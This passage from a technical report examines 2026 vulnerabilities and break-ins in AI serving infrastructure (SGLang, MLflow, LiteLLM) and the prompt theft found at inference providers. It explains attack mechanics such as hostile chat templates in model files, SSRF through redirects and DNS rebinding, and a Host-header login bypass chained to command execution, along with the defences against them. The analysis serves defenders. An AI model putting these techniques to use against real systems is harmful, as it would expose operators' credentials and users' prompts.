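| CVE-2026-15969 | 30 July | Request to load an adapter, a small addition to a model | None at publication |
| CVE-2026-15976 | 30 July | Weight file loaded as a pickle | None at publication |
| CVE-2026-111391 | 16 October | Text that the engine evaluates as code | Listed as affecting versions up to 0.5.22; 0.5.23 followed on 30 October |

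CVE-2026-7301 was in the same image and video component as the broker. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) explains that the component's scheduler, which assigns the work, also unpickled incoming messages and by default listened on every network interface. CVE-2026-14890 was a similar flaw in a backup subsystem for very large models. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) credits the maintainers with starting to move the engine to msgpack. But pickle was still the default for messages between processes, and operators had to change a setting in the code to turn it off.

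That was still the case on 30 July, when CERT/CC published six more flaws. One of them, CVE-2026-15969, let attackers bypass the pickle filter, as the maintainer had predicted in March. Two others could expose credentials without running any code. In one, SGLang fetched images from addresses in users' requests without checking them, an SSRF flaw that could give an attacker access to internal services and cloud metadata. In the other, it included API keys in responses to requests for server information if the operator had set only an administrator's key.

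On 30 July, CERT/CC reported that it knew of no patch for any of the six. *CVE-2026-15976* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists SGLang versions up to 0.5.15 as affected. That is poor evidence that 0.5.16 fixes the flaw, because SGLang had released 0.5.16 on 25 July, before CERT/CC's report.

In versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22, the October flaw let remote attackers run Python code through a function that evaluates filters, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026). The flaw did not involve pickle, so replacing pickle everywhere would not have fixed it. In November, attackers used a code execution flaw in SGLang to enter an inference provider's servers, according to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026). The published reports do not link that flaw to a CVE number.

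### Code that arrives inside a model file

An attacker can use a hostile model file without connecting to the server, because the operator downloads the file. CVE-2026-5760 could be exploited this way. Chat models expect a conversation in a particular layout, with markers that show who wrote each part, so publishers supply a chat template that arranges the messages. Many templates use Jinja2, a template language with conditions and loops. Jinja2 includes a sandbox, a restricted mode meant to prevent template injection.

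SGLang did not use the sandbox in its reranking function, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query. According to CERT/CC, an attacker could put a hostile template in a GGUF file, a format that stores a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) together with its settings. The attacker's code ran only after the server had loaded the file and then received a reranking request, which could come from an ordinary user unaware of the attack.

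MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) shows that the number was reserved on 7 April and the entry published on 20 April. CERT/CC had again received no reply from the maintainers. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, an AI-generated summary from a cloud security company, on 29 April developers merged a fix that turned on the sandbox, and version 0.5.11 included it. Snyk, a company that tracks flaws in software packages, lists no fixed version, and CERT/CC last revised its notice two days before the merge. An operator who relied on either source could conclude that upgrading would not help.

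Other engines had already had this problem. The Hacker News (2026) cites CVE-2024-34359 in llama_cpp_python, a package for running models from Python, and CVE-2025-61620, which vLLM fixed in late 2025. The severity scores range from 6.5 for vLLM's flaw to 9.7 for llama_cpp_python's and 9.8 for SGLang's. SGLang's flaw has the same score as its open broker port, although the attacker must first persuade someone to load a particular model. That score overstates the risk for an operator who loads only models made in-house, but it may be about right for a company that lets customers choose models.

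An operator can protect an engine's internal ports by finding out which ones it opens, restricting them to the engine's own machines and turning off unused components. These steps do not stop a hostile template. The law firm told Larkfield which public model it wanted, and Larkfield's own systems would have fetched the file through any firewall. To guard against hostile model files, Larkfield would have to decide whose models it accepts and keep to an exact version of each, so that a publisher, or a thief with the publisher's token, cannot change the file later. It should also assume that any model may be hostile and run the engine with few credentials and only the outside connections it needs.

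CVE-2026-15976 involved both routes. The flaw was in a function that replaces the weights of a running engine, for example with files from Hugging Face. Choosing a trusted model at start-up gives little protection if outsiders can call that function and choose the replacement.

### Safer formats and scanning

Many model files are also pickles, because PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to build models, long saved weights that way. Hugging Face developed safetensors as a replacement. A safetensors file starts with a list of each tensor's name, number type, dimensions and position in the file, followed by the numbers. Unlike pickle, the format gives a file's author no way to specify code for the loader to run, though the loader could still have bugs.

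This protects an operator only if the loader refuses other formats, since an attacker who publishes a model also chooses how to save it. In CVE-2026-15976, SGLang could fall back to loading a weight file as an unrestricted pickle. The patch that CERT/CC drafted in March for SGLang's broker had a similar weakness: it tried to read each message as msgpack and, if that failed, passed the message to pickle. Both fallbacks kept older data working but still allowed unsafe pickle loading. Orca considered the broker's fallback acceptable for a transition, provided that the port accepted only local connections.

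Companies and model hubs that cannot give up pickle files can scan them. A scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and compares the functions they would call with a list. If the list names forbidden functions, the scanner misses any dangerous function that its authors did not think of. A list of permitted functions is stricter, but it also rejects harmless models that use unusual functions. SGLang's pickle filter combined the two, and the attack on it in CVE-2026-15969 succeeded because its list of forbidden functions was incomplete. A scanner has more time than a filter inside a running engine, but its list can be incomplete too, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a file is safe. A warning is still a good reason to reject a file.

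Monitoring the engine's behavior can catch attacks that a scan misses. Orca suggests checking whether SGLang starts unexpected programs, such as a command shell, or connects to unfamiliar destinations. An engine rarely needs to do either, so these signs can reveal hostile code whether it came from a pickle or a template. By the time they appear, however, the code is already running and may have read any credentials it can access.

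A safe weight format also leaves the rest of the model package unprotected. Exploiting CVE-2026-5760 required no pickle, because the hostile part was a template in the file's metadata, and the same template could accompany weights saved as safetensors. A package also contains files for the tokenizer, which divides text into the units a model processes. AI Alert's *CVE-2026-7669* describes a medium-severity deserialisation flaw in the code that loads these files in SGLang versions up to 0.5.9.

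Some publishers also supply Python code with a model because its design is too new for the standard libraries. The model's configuration file specifies which code the library loads. Libraries commonly require the operator's permission before running this code. An operator who agrees is installing a program from the publisher, whatever format the weights are in, and should review the code as they would any other program. Datasets can also contain code, as the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 showed.

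## Break-ins at inference providers, November 2026

Researchers found most of SGLang's known flaws through testing. In November 2026, an attacker used one to break into NEAR AI, an inference provider (a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access to them). NEAR AI advertises private inference, so the break-in also tested the hardware protection behind that claim. That month, researchers revealed that attackers had been stealing customers' prompts from inside three inference providers, in one case since July, without any of the three noticing.

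### The attack on NEAR AI

NEAR AI published its incident report on 9 November, a day after the attack. The attacker used the SGLang flaw to run code on one inference server, and from there gained access to other parts of the company's infrastructure, though the report does not explain how. NEAR AI later revoked all administrator credentials. This could mean the attacker had found some of them on the server, but companies also revoke credentials as a precaution.

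The attacker then reached the internal system behind Private Chat, a product that NEAR AI had deprecated but left running. The attacker also reached an old installation of NEAR AI Agents, the company's service for running AI agents. The company's findings differ in how certain they are:

| Data | What NEAR AI found |
|---|---|
| Names and email addresses of about 100 Private Chat users, with plan and balance for some | The attacker downloaded them |
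| Chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents | The attacker retrieved them |
| API keys of two NEAR AI Cloud customers | Logs exposed them |
| Requests that the server processed on 8 November, including confidential ones | The attacker could have read them |
| Stored Private Chat conversations and uploaded files | No sign of access |

The requests may be the most serious loss, but NEAR AI may never be able to confirm whether they were taken. Downloading account details from a database usually leaves a record, but code that reads requests inside a running engine may leave none. The confirmed losses could also grow, because NEAR AI described them as the results of its investigation "to date", although it stated in the same report that it had completed a full forensic review.

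### Why the protected hardware did not keep requests private

NEAR AI processes confidential requests inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area meant to keep data private even from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the area's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. An administrator who inspects the memory from outside, or an intruder who takes over the machine's main operating system, should see only encrypted data.

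An engine cannot compute answers from encrypted text at any practical speed, so requests have to be readable inside the TEE. SGLang ran there, so when the attacker exploited its flaw, the attacker's code also ran there and could read the requests. NEAR AI acknowledged that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". Nothing in its report suggests that the hardware failed. If the attacker had broken into the machine's main operating system instead, the TEE should have kept the requests unreadable.

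A TEE does not normally limit which other systems the program inside it can contact, so operators need separate network rules for that. At NEAR AI, the attacker was able to get from the inference server to other internal systems. The 18 agents ran outside the TEE, so it could not have protected their data.

Attestation lets customers check which software is running in a TEE. As the software loads, the hardware computes a hash, a short value that changes if any part of the software changes, and signs it with a key tied to the chip. A customer can compare the signed hash with the hash of the published software. If they match, the operator has not substituted a version that, for example, secretly copies prompts. NEAR AI publishes the code, dependencies and deployment settings of its confidential service so that anyone can make this comparison.

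Attestation does not show whether the software is safe. If the server had loaded the version of SGLang that NEAR AI had published, the hashes would have matched despite the flaw. The hash usually covers only what the machine loaded at startup, so it would not reveal code that an attacker later ran inside the engine. Attestation is more useful after a repair, because customers can check that a server is running the corrected engine. But they need to know which version is corrected, and NEAR AI has not named the affected versions.

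### How keys end up in logs

NEAR AI has not explained how the two customers' API keys got into logs, or whether the attacker used them. Keys usually get into logs by accident. Engineers who log whole requests while looking for a fault also log the API key in each one. Some programs put the key in the web address, which many servers log by default. A program that crashes may write its settings, including its environment variables, into an error report. Operators can mask keys before they reach a log, but a filter that checks only one part of a request will miss a key in another.

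Agents make this problem worse, because their logs often contain everything they read and every command they run. If an agent opens a configuration file, any password in it can end up in the log. An October 2026 break-in at Fireworks AI, another inference provider, led to the theft of such records. David (2026) explains in *Fireworks AI Breach* that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had issued Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Cursor says that the stolen key was used to open the store and that unmasked credentials in the records led to a tampered programming extension in its marketplace's cache.

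### NEAR AI's response and what it has not disclosed

After detecting the attacker, NEAR AI revoked all active sessions and administrator credentials, replaced all agent tokens, rotated its remaining credentials, took Private Chat offline and installed a fix for SGLang on all of its inference servers. It had to revoke sessions because a session, which proves that someone has already logged in, can keep working after a password change. It had to fix every server because an attacker could have used the same flaw on the others, and new credentials would do little to protect a server that an intruder could still enter.

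The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reports that NEAR AI has not disclosed several details, including a CVE number and whether SGLang's developers have released a fix. Other companies that run SGLang therefore cannot tell whether they are exposed. NEAR AI reported the flaw to the SGLang project, which suggests it thought the developers did not know about it. If they did not, keeping SGLang up to date would not have prevented the attack.

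NEAR AI confirmed that the attacker had accessed some users' account details or agents, and it contacted those users. It wrote in a follow-up post that no one else needed to do anything. It has not said whether it contacted the people whose requests passed through the server on 8 November. If it did not, the advice was too reassuring, because a request can contain a password or key that the sender would need to change. Some of those people may not know that they use NEAR AI. The Hacker News reported that the browser company Brave runs some chats with its Leo assistant in a TEE that NEAR AI operates. NEAR AI has not said whether the affected server handled any of those chats.

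### How planted keys revealed three breaches

NEAR AI detected its own intruder, but the three providers in the second case learned of theirs from researchers at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, reported the results of sending two million prompts containing canary tokens, planted secrets that alert their owner when someone uses them.

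Each prompt contained a web address and fake AWS keys for an empty account, none of which appeared anywhere else, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. If someone opened an address or tried to log in with a key, the researchers could tell which prompt that person or program had read.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach, in which a thief took a couple of hundred planted AWS keys in late October. Dragos had sent each key in a single request to a single provider, so there is little doubt about where the thief got them. The thief had copied every request Dragos sent during a few short periods, including some that the provider rejected before a model ran. Dragos concluded that the thief was copying requests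 where they first arrived, rather than deeper in the inference system. A TEE around the engine would have prevented this only if the requests had stayed encrypted until they reached the TEE.

The attackers wanted access to cloud accounts. In some cases they tested stolen keys within hours, then searched the account for stored files and secrets and tried to create new users and keys to keep access. This produced tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Customers' prompts passed through the same systems, and Dragos thought the attackers had almost certainly copied the prompts too.

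Dragos also found that keys from two of the providers had been tried from the same rented server, and inferred that one attacker had probably broken into both. Someone who bought data from two separate thieves could have left the same trace, so the evidence for a single attacker is weaker than the evidence for the breaches. The count of three is a minimum, because the method detects a theft only if someone tries to use the stolen secrets. Someone who copied prompts to read the business plans or source code in them might never try a planted key.

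The Hacker News does not explain how the attackers entered the three providers or link the break-ins to SGLang. Together AI, an inference provider, has explained a leak of its own. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the company had collected samples of customers' prompts for testing, mainly on four days in June and July, and stored them in a private Hugging Face repository. An AI coding agent then included a credential for that repository in code it published on GitHub. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, an outsider used the credential to download the samples, which contained five of the researchers' planted credentials, and then tested secrets found in them. The outsider did not need to run any code on Together's servers. The dates are consistent with the earliest of the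 three breaches, which began in mid-July, but Dragos has not named the providers.

### OpenRouter's removals

OpenRouter is a hosted AI gateway that gives customers access to models from many inference providers. On 22 November it responded to Dragos's findings, which showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers, notified all customers who might be affected, and removed 125 endpoints from its zero-data-retention list. An endpoint here is one provider's service for one model, and zero data retention means the provider does not routinely store prompts and answers after processing them.

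The three dropped providers may differ from the three that attackers had entered. OpenRouter had not named them by 1 December, and its announcement also covered providers that appeared to be violating their own data policies without any break-in. OpenRouter removed some of the 125 endpoints only as a precaution, so that figure is not a count of breaches.

### What a promise of zero retention can mean

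In two of the three breaches, attackers stole requests that Dragos had marked for zero retention, according to the German blog post *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026). This does not prove that the providers kept the requests after answering them. A server has to hold a request while it prepares the answer, and an intruder can copy it then. A provider could therefore keep its zero-retention promise and still expose every prompt that arrived during the intrusion.

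Keeping the promise to delete prompts limits what an intruder can take from earlier days. A thief could still take Together's samples because the company had stored them. Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that the Fireworks attackers also accessed stored chat transcripts, from fewer than 1% of the workspaces on Notion, an online document service. If a provider really deletes each prompt after answering it, an attacker has to stay on the server and copy new ones as they come in. That gives defenders more time to notice, but the providers in the breaches that Dragos found did not notice the intruders in that time.

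Dragos also found signs that some companies ignored the setting. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos did not name, opened the planted web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. The Chinese AI company MiniMax responded to OpenRouter's report on 24 November, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the Chinese version of the anoni.net article. MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some requests, including ones marked for zero retention, stored them in a security log and opened some of them. It said it had since turned this off for the affected routes, deleted the addresses and found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties.

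An automatic visit to a web address can cause harm, because some private links work without a login and are in effect credentials, but it does not show that anyone kept the whole prompt. Dragos had stronger evidence of retention in another case. Twenty-four days after the researchers sent one prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and people opened it from six devices within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so it concluded that whoever posted it had read a stored copy of the prompt.

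A customer may not know which companies receive a prompt. Requests sent through a gateway often pass through more than one intermediary before reaching a model, and each can read the full text. Dragos found one router that forwarded some requests to a marketplace without telling its customers. Some sellers there offered the lowest prices and recorded the prompts they received. One of them, working from a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. Larkfield could truthfully promise the law firm that it stored no prompts, but if its gateway used an outside provider, Larkfield would have to rely on the promises of every company along the route.

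OpenRouter plans to run tests like Dragos's regularly, check whether providers forward requests to third parties, and require validation before it restores any endpoint to the list. These tests can catch a provider that breaks its promise, but a provider that passes may still be storing prompts that nobody has opened or used. Customers can limit the damage by keeping passwords and keys out of their prompts. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised people who had used three of them to treat any confidential information they had sent as leaked and to revoke any exposed keys. The same advice would apply to anyone who sent a working key to NEAR AI on 8 November.

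## Cloud credentials taken through MLflow without running code

In August 2026, attackers tried to take cloud credentials from servers running MLflow, the experiment tracker, without running code on those servers. They used a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw, CVE-2026-64849, to make MLflow request the credentials and return the response. The intruder at NEAR AI, by contrast, ran code on an inference server before reaching anything else.

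### Why an MLflow server has access to model storage

According to MLflow's *Artifact Stores*, the software keeps the settings and measurements of each training run in a database, and large files such as model weights, images and datasets in an artifact store. The artifact store is a local folder by default. This is of little use when researchers and the server work on different machines, so companies often use a cloud storage bucket, a named container for files.

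The operator gives the MLflow server access to the storage bucket once, at start-up, and the server then fetches and saves files for all its users under its own cloud identity. Researchers therefore don't need to keep cloud keys on their laptops. But MLflow warns that anyone who can use the server can get any stored file that its identity can open. On AWS, that identity is often the machine's role, whose temporary credentials come from the instance metadata service.

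MLflow can also send webhooks, which are automatic messages to an address a user chooses. A team might use one to start a safety test whenever someone registers a new version of a model. A function for testing webhooks sends a sample message and shows the user the reply.

### How SSRF turns a server into a go-between

An SSRF attack exploits an ordinary feature that makes a server contact an address supplied by a user. Webhooks, link previews and image imports all work this way. The attacker supplies an address that only the server can reach, such as that of an internal database. The server sends the request, and the internal service responds because the request came from inside the network. The attacker can read the response if the feature displays it, and otherwise may still learn from an error or a delay whether anything responded.

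The metadata service is an easy target because its address is the same on every machine in a given cloud, so an attacker doesn't need to know the victim's network. It accepts requests only from its own machine, but it cannot distinguish a program's own requests from those an outsider causes the program to send. The response contains a temporary access key, the matching secrets and an expiry time. The attacker can use the key and secrets from any computer to sign requests to the cloud provider, unless the owner has restricted where they work. The service can also return the machine's start-up script, in which operators sometimes leave passwords.

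### CVE-2026-64849

MLflow's developers had already tried to block this attack. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in which MLflow versions before 3.9.0 accepted webhook addresses without checking them. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that version 3.10.0, released in February 2026, added SSRF protection that attackers could bypass.

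The new check covered only the address that the user entered. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) gives two ways around it. An attacker's website could pass the check and then redirect the server to an internal address. The attacker could also use DNS rebinding, as in the browser attack on Ray, to make a domain name point to a public address during the check and to an internal one when the server connected. In both cases MLflow returned the internal service's reply. Version 3.15.0 fixed the flaw by checking the actual address of every connection as soon as the server makes it, according to the security company Miggo.

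According to MLflow's advisory, as reported by SecurityWeek, the default MLflow server offers its webhook functions without authentication. The flaw does not bypass MLflow's built-in login where the operator has turned it on. However, Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* shows that this login came with a default administrator password until version 3.16.1 removed it on 17 September. Operators who used the login but kept that password could still have been exposed.

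The vulnerability affects MLflow versions from 3.3.0, released in August 2025, up to but not including 3.15.0. In August 2026, MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), listed every version before 3.15.0, and press reports repeated this. OpenCVE lists the corrected range. Listing too many versions was less dangerous than listing too few, as the entry for Ray's missing authentication did.

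MLflow released a fix on 31 July, and the flaw became public on 2 August, according to Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026). The CVE entry followed on 17 August, and attacks began within hours. Operators had 17 days to upgrade but little reason to hurry. MLflow promoted version 3.15.0 for its smarter assistant and shareable tables, and did not include the flaw among the announcement's highlights. Scanners that search by CVE number could not have flagged the flaw before 17 August.

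The security company watchTowr saw the attacks on its honeypots. Yordan Ganchev, a threat intelligence specialist there, told Cyber Daily that attackers were targeting cloud-hosted servers "in an attempt to extract credentials and secrets". CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) confirmed the listing the same day. CISA gave US federal agencies two weeks to act, until 2 September, compared with three days for the Ray flaw it had listed that week.

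The honeypot evidence shows that attackers used the flaw, but not what they obtained from real companies, because a honeypot holds no genuine credentials. The security vendor Rescana wrote in *Active Exploitation of MLflow SSRF Vulnerability (CVE-2026-64849) Enables Cloud Credential Theft* that several organisations had traced intrusions in their cloud accounts to MLflow, and that thieves had used stolen credentials to install cryptocurrency miners and create new users. Neither watchTowr's published remarks nor the official notices confirm this.

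The number of exposed servers is also unknown. MLflow has more than 60 million downloads a month, according to SecurityWeek, but automated systems can download the same package repeatedly. Robbie Mueller of the security company ArmorCode warned in Cyber Daily against estimating exposure from downloads, and added that companies may not know which of their MLflow servers are reachable from the internet.

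### Theft without an unexpected process

In this attack, the attacker can steal credentials without running a command on the system. Monitoring for unfamiliar programs could have caught the miners on Ray clusters, but it would not detect this attack because the only program involved is MLflow, which sends a message and displays the reply, as it was built to do.

Network monitoring is more useful, but a connection to the metadata service is not suspicious in itself, because an MLflow server with a cloud role contacts it regularly to renew its own credentials. A webhook that nobody on the team created, or a webhook test that ends at an internal address, is a better sign of an attack.

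The theft may be easier to detect in the cloud account. A role assigned to one server should normally be used only from that server's network, so a request signed with its credentials from elsewhere should trigger an alarm. But unless the owner has turned on logging for reads of individual stored files, a thief could copy every model in a bucket without leaving an entry in AWS's audit log.

CISA's changing assessment shows how hard such a flaw is to rate. According to OpenCVE's change history, the agency first rated the technical impact as partial, raised it to total when it recorded active attacks, and then lowered it to partial again. "Partial" fairly describes the damage to MLflow, since the attacker does not control the server, but it does not account for what the attacker can reach elsewhere with the server's cloud role.

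A stolen role can also lead to code execution later. If the artifact store contains models saved as pickles and the role can write to the bucket, an attacker can replace one of those files with a malicious pickle. The attacker's code will then run on the next machine that loads the model without restricting unpickling, which may be an inference server the attacker could not reach directly.

### What a session token stops

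In 2019, an intruder used SSRF to take a role's credentials from Capital One, an American bank, and copied data on about 100 million people in the United States. That November, AWS introduced a second version of its metadata service that requires a session token. A program must first get the token, using a different type of request from the one that loads a web page, and then attach it to every later request. AWS customers can make the token compulsory or also accept requests without one to keep older software working.

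Requiring a token blocks SSRF attacks in which the attacker controls only the address of the server's request, because the attacker cannot change the request's type or add a token to it. CVE-2026-64849 appears to be a flaw of this kind, because in the public descriptions the attacker controls where MLflow sends its request but not the request's type or headers. If so, the attacks could have taken credentials only from AWS machines that still accepted requests without a token.

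Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure require a special label on each metadata request, which has a similar effect. This is a reason to be cautious about Rescana's account, which lists both as targets. Attackers may well have tried them, but an attempt through this flaw should have failed unless they found a way to add the label.

The token does not help when a flaw lets the attacker choose a request's method and headers as well as its address. A misconfigured proxy that forwards a visitor's whole request can allow this, although AWS refuses token requests that carry a header many proxies add. The token also does not stop an attacker who can run code on the machine, because that code can request a token like any other program.

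A compulsory token also protects only the metadata service. An SSRF flaw can still reach internal databases and administration pages, some of which require no password because their owners expect no outsiders on the network. MLflow's developers have since fixed another SSRF flaw, in the component that passes requests to model providers, according to Releasebot. Operators therefore need to require the token and limit which internal addresses the server can contact.

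### The LMDeploy flaw of April 2026

Four months earlier, attackers had used SSRF against LMDeploy, an open-source inference engine. LMDeploy can run models that answer questions about images, and users can supply a link instead of uploading a picture. The engine fetched these links without checking whether they led to an internal address, a flaw registered as CVE-2026-33626. SGLang had the same flaw, which CERT/CC disclosed in July.

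The cloud security company Sysdig recorded an attack on an LMDeploy honeypot less than 13 hours after the flaw became public. Within a few minutes, the attacker used the image loader to look for the metadata service, two kinds of database and an administration page. As with MLflow, this evidence comes from a honeypot, so it shows what the attacker was looking for but not whether any real victims lost anything.

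MLflow's test function returned the text of the reply, so an attacker could have read any credentials in it. LMDeploy tried to open the reply as an image, so text such as credentials would have been harder to read. The attacker could still find out which services existed and use that to plan a second attack. Requiring a session token would have protected the credentials on an LMDeploy server too, but it would not have prevented the search for databases.

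The fixes also affect users differently. A company that does not use webhooks can block MLflow's outgoing messages without losing anything. An image model that accepts links has to fetch addresses chosen by strangers, so its operator must either check every connection, including redirects, or require users to upload their images.

### One bucket or all of them

Suppose Larkfield, the small hosting company, opens its MLflow server to the internet so that the law firm can follow its training run. The server has no login, and its machine does not require a session token. Larkfield has three buckets: 200 gigabytes of models and results from MLflow, 1,500 gigabytes of customers' documents, and 20 gigabytes of database backups. A thief uses the SSRF flaw to take the role's credentials, which expire in five hours, and can copy 100 megabytes a second.

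If the role can read only the MLflow bucket, the thief can copy the whole bucket in about 33 minutes. This gives the thief Larkfield's models, including the one trained on the law firm's documents, but not the documents themselves or the backups. In the remaining time, the thief can only copy the same files again and any new ones that Larkfield adds.

If the role can read every bucket, copying all 1,720 gigabytes takes about 4 hours and 47 minutes, just within the five hours. An attacker short of time would start with the backups, which take less than four minutes to copy and may contain customers' API keys that never expire and so would still work after the cloud credential stopped working.

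| What the thief copies | What it opens | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| A signed download link | One file | 5 minutes by default |
| Credentials for the MLflow bucket | 200 gigabytes of models and results | 5 hours |
| Credentials for all buckets | 1,720 gigabytes, including documents and backups | 5 hours, and longer for any keys in the backups |

For downloads from Amazon's storage, MLflow's server can create the signed link shown in the table, which lets a user's browser fetch one file directly. A stolen link exposes only that file, but the server still needs a role to create the links, so the broader credential stays on the machine.

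Broad roles are common partly because they are convenient and partly because instructions recommend them. AWS's *roleArn*, a reference page for its managed version of MLflow, advises giving the server's role full access to Amazon's storage service. The sample role in an AWS set-up guide allows reading, writing and listing on all storage resources. These pages do not cover the self-hosted servers that attackers targeted, but an operator who copied the sample role for a self-hosted server would create the second situation in the example.

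Write permission makes the broad role even riskier. The sample's wording also covers changes to a bucket's access rules, so a thief with five hours of access could let an outside account read the bucket indefinitely. Larkfield would have to check the access rules of every bucket, even after the stolen credentials had expired.

The thief can also return for new credentials as long as the flaw remains, so Larkfield should first upgrade MLflow or disconnect it, and then tell AWS to refuse all credentials already issued to the role. The second step briefly interrupts Larkfield's own server, which must fetch new credentials.

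## The LiteLLM gateway break-in and the keys it held

The cloud credentials that attackers sought through MLflow expire within hours, but the provider keys in an AI gateway usually have no expiry date. In August 2026, Microsoft described a break-in on a machine running the LiteLLM gateway. The attacker ran commands through the gateway, copied the secrets in its settings, used one to open its database, and installed a cryptocurrency miner.

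### What LiteLLM does with its keys

LiteLLM, made by BerriAI, translates requests from OpenAI's format into the formats other model providers accept, so a company can switch providers without rewriting its applications. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026), companies also use it to control costs and manage their keys in one place.

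An application identifies itself to LiteLLM with a virtual key, which LiteLLM issues and no model provider recognises. LiteLLM looks up the key in its database, checks what the holder may use, and forwards the request with the company's own provider key, so applications never need to hold a provider key. If one of Larkfield's customers published a virtual key by mistake, Larkfield could cancel it without interrupting anyone else. But this means Larkfield has to keep all its provider keys in a program that every customer can contact.

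| Secret | Its purpose | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider keys | Identify the company to each model provider | Use the provider's models directly, outside the gateway's limits and logs |
| Virtual keys | Identify an application or team to the gateway | Use the models that the key allows, up to any spending limit |
| Master key | Gives an administrator control of the gateway | Change settings, issue new virtual keys and read the stored provider keys |
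| Database password | Lets the gateway open its own records | Copy model settings and the records of virtual keys |

Operators often supply the master key, the database password and some provider keys as environment variables when the gateway starts. LiteLLM can also keep provider keys in its database.

### A command flaw and a login flaw

LiteLLM supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools such as databases and code repositories. Some of these tools run as programs on the gateway's machine, and LiteLLM starts each one with a command from its settings. A preview function let users test a tool before saving it. According to MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the preview ran whatever command the user entered, with the gateway's permissions. This flaw, CVE-2026-42271, affected versions from 1.74.2 up to but not including 1.83.7.

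The preview required a valid LiteLLM key but did not check the holder's role. An employee with permission to use only one chat model could therefore run commands on the machine that held all the provider keys.

CVE-2026-48710 removed that obstacle in some installations. The flaw was in Starlette, a Python framework that LiteLLM uses to handle web requests. Each request contains a path, which identifies the page or function requested, and a Host header, which gives the name of the website. Starlette joined the two to rebuild the full address but did not reject invalid characters in the header, according to *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette*, an advisory from X41 D-Sec, the security company that found the flaw. An attacker could tamper with the header so that the rebuilt address contained a different path from the real one, which Starlette still used to deliver the request.

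LiteLLM's login check relied on the rebuilt address. LiteLLM's *Fixed in 1.84.0+* explains that the check could therefore treat a request as one for a public page while the gateway sent it to a protected function. An attacker could use this to reach the preview without a key and run commands through it.

Neither flaw alone received the highest severity score. The command flaw scored 8.7 out of 10. The Starlette flaw scored 7 in X41 D-Sec's advisory and 6.5 in the one published with the fix. SecWest's *BadHost* criticises the latter for understating the effect on AI software. Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* gives the combination a full 10. The lower scores are defensible for each flaw alone, because the harm from the Starlette flaw depends on what the program that uses Starlette does. But an operator who patched in order of severity could have left both for later.

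| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 January | X41 D-Sec finds the Starlette flaw |
| 25 April | LiteLLM's advisory on the command flaw |
| 8 May | The CVE entry for the command flaw appears |
| 21 May | Starlette's developers release the fix, version 1.0.1 |
| 1 June | Horizon3.ai confirms that the two flaws work together |
| 8 June | CISA lists the command flaw as exploited |
| 22 June | CISA's deadline for US federal agencies |

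The April date comes from GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026). Horizon3.ai dates LiteLLM's fix to 8 May, probably because the CVE entry appeared that day.

Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), BerriAI's chief executive and chief technology officer, wrote in *Security Update* that the fix, version 1.83.7, lets only administrators use the preview and restricts the commands that start tools to a short list. The list includes Python, which can run almost any code, so it does little to restrain a hostile administrator. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that LiteLLM is still designed to let administrators start programs on the machine it runs on, and that researchers had used this to take control of version 1.88.0. Anyone who obtains the master key can therefore run code even on a gateway with the fix.

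Upgrading to 1.83.7 did not repair the login check. Help Net Security and Horizon3.ai both mention that this version updated Starlette, but Starlette's developers had not yet released their fix. LiteLLM changed its own login check in version 1.84.0 and corrected similar code in later releases. An operator who stopped at 1.83.7 and did not upgrade Starlette separately could have left management functions open to strangers.

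Dholakia and Jaffer list the command flaw under a different number, CVE-2026-30623, and GitLab lists the weakness in LiteLLM's login check as CVE-2026-49468. The two flaws therefore have four CVE numbers between them, and a search for one number may find only part of the advice.

When CISA listed the command flaw, Help Net Security noted that no details of the attacks were available and that nobody had confirmed attackers were also using the Starlette flaw. The listing shows that attackers ran commands through LiteLLM, but some may have had a valid key.

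### From the gateway process to the database

Microsoft's investigators worked from records of the programs that ran on the compromised machine and the systems those programs contacted. They inferred with high confidence that the attacker had entered through the exposed gateway, because it had started command shells and Python programs, which it does not need for routing requests. They made a weaker claim about the two flaws, calling the activity "consistent with" them. An attacker with a stolen virtual key or the master key could have left similar traces.

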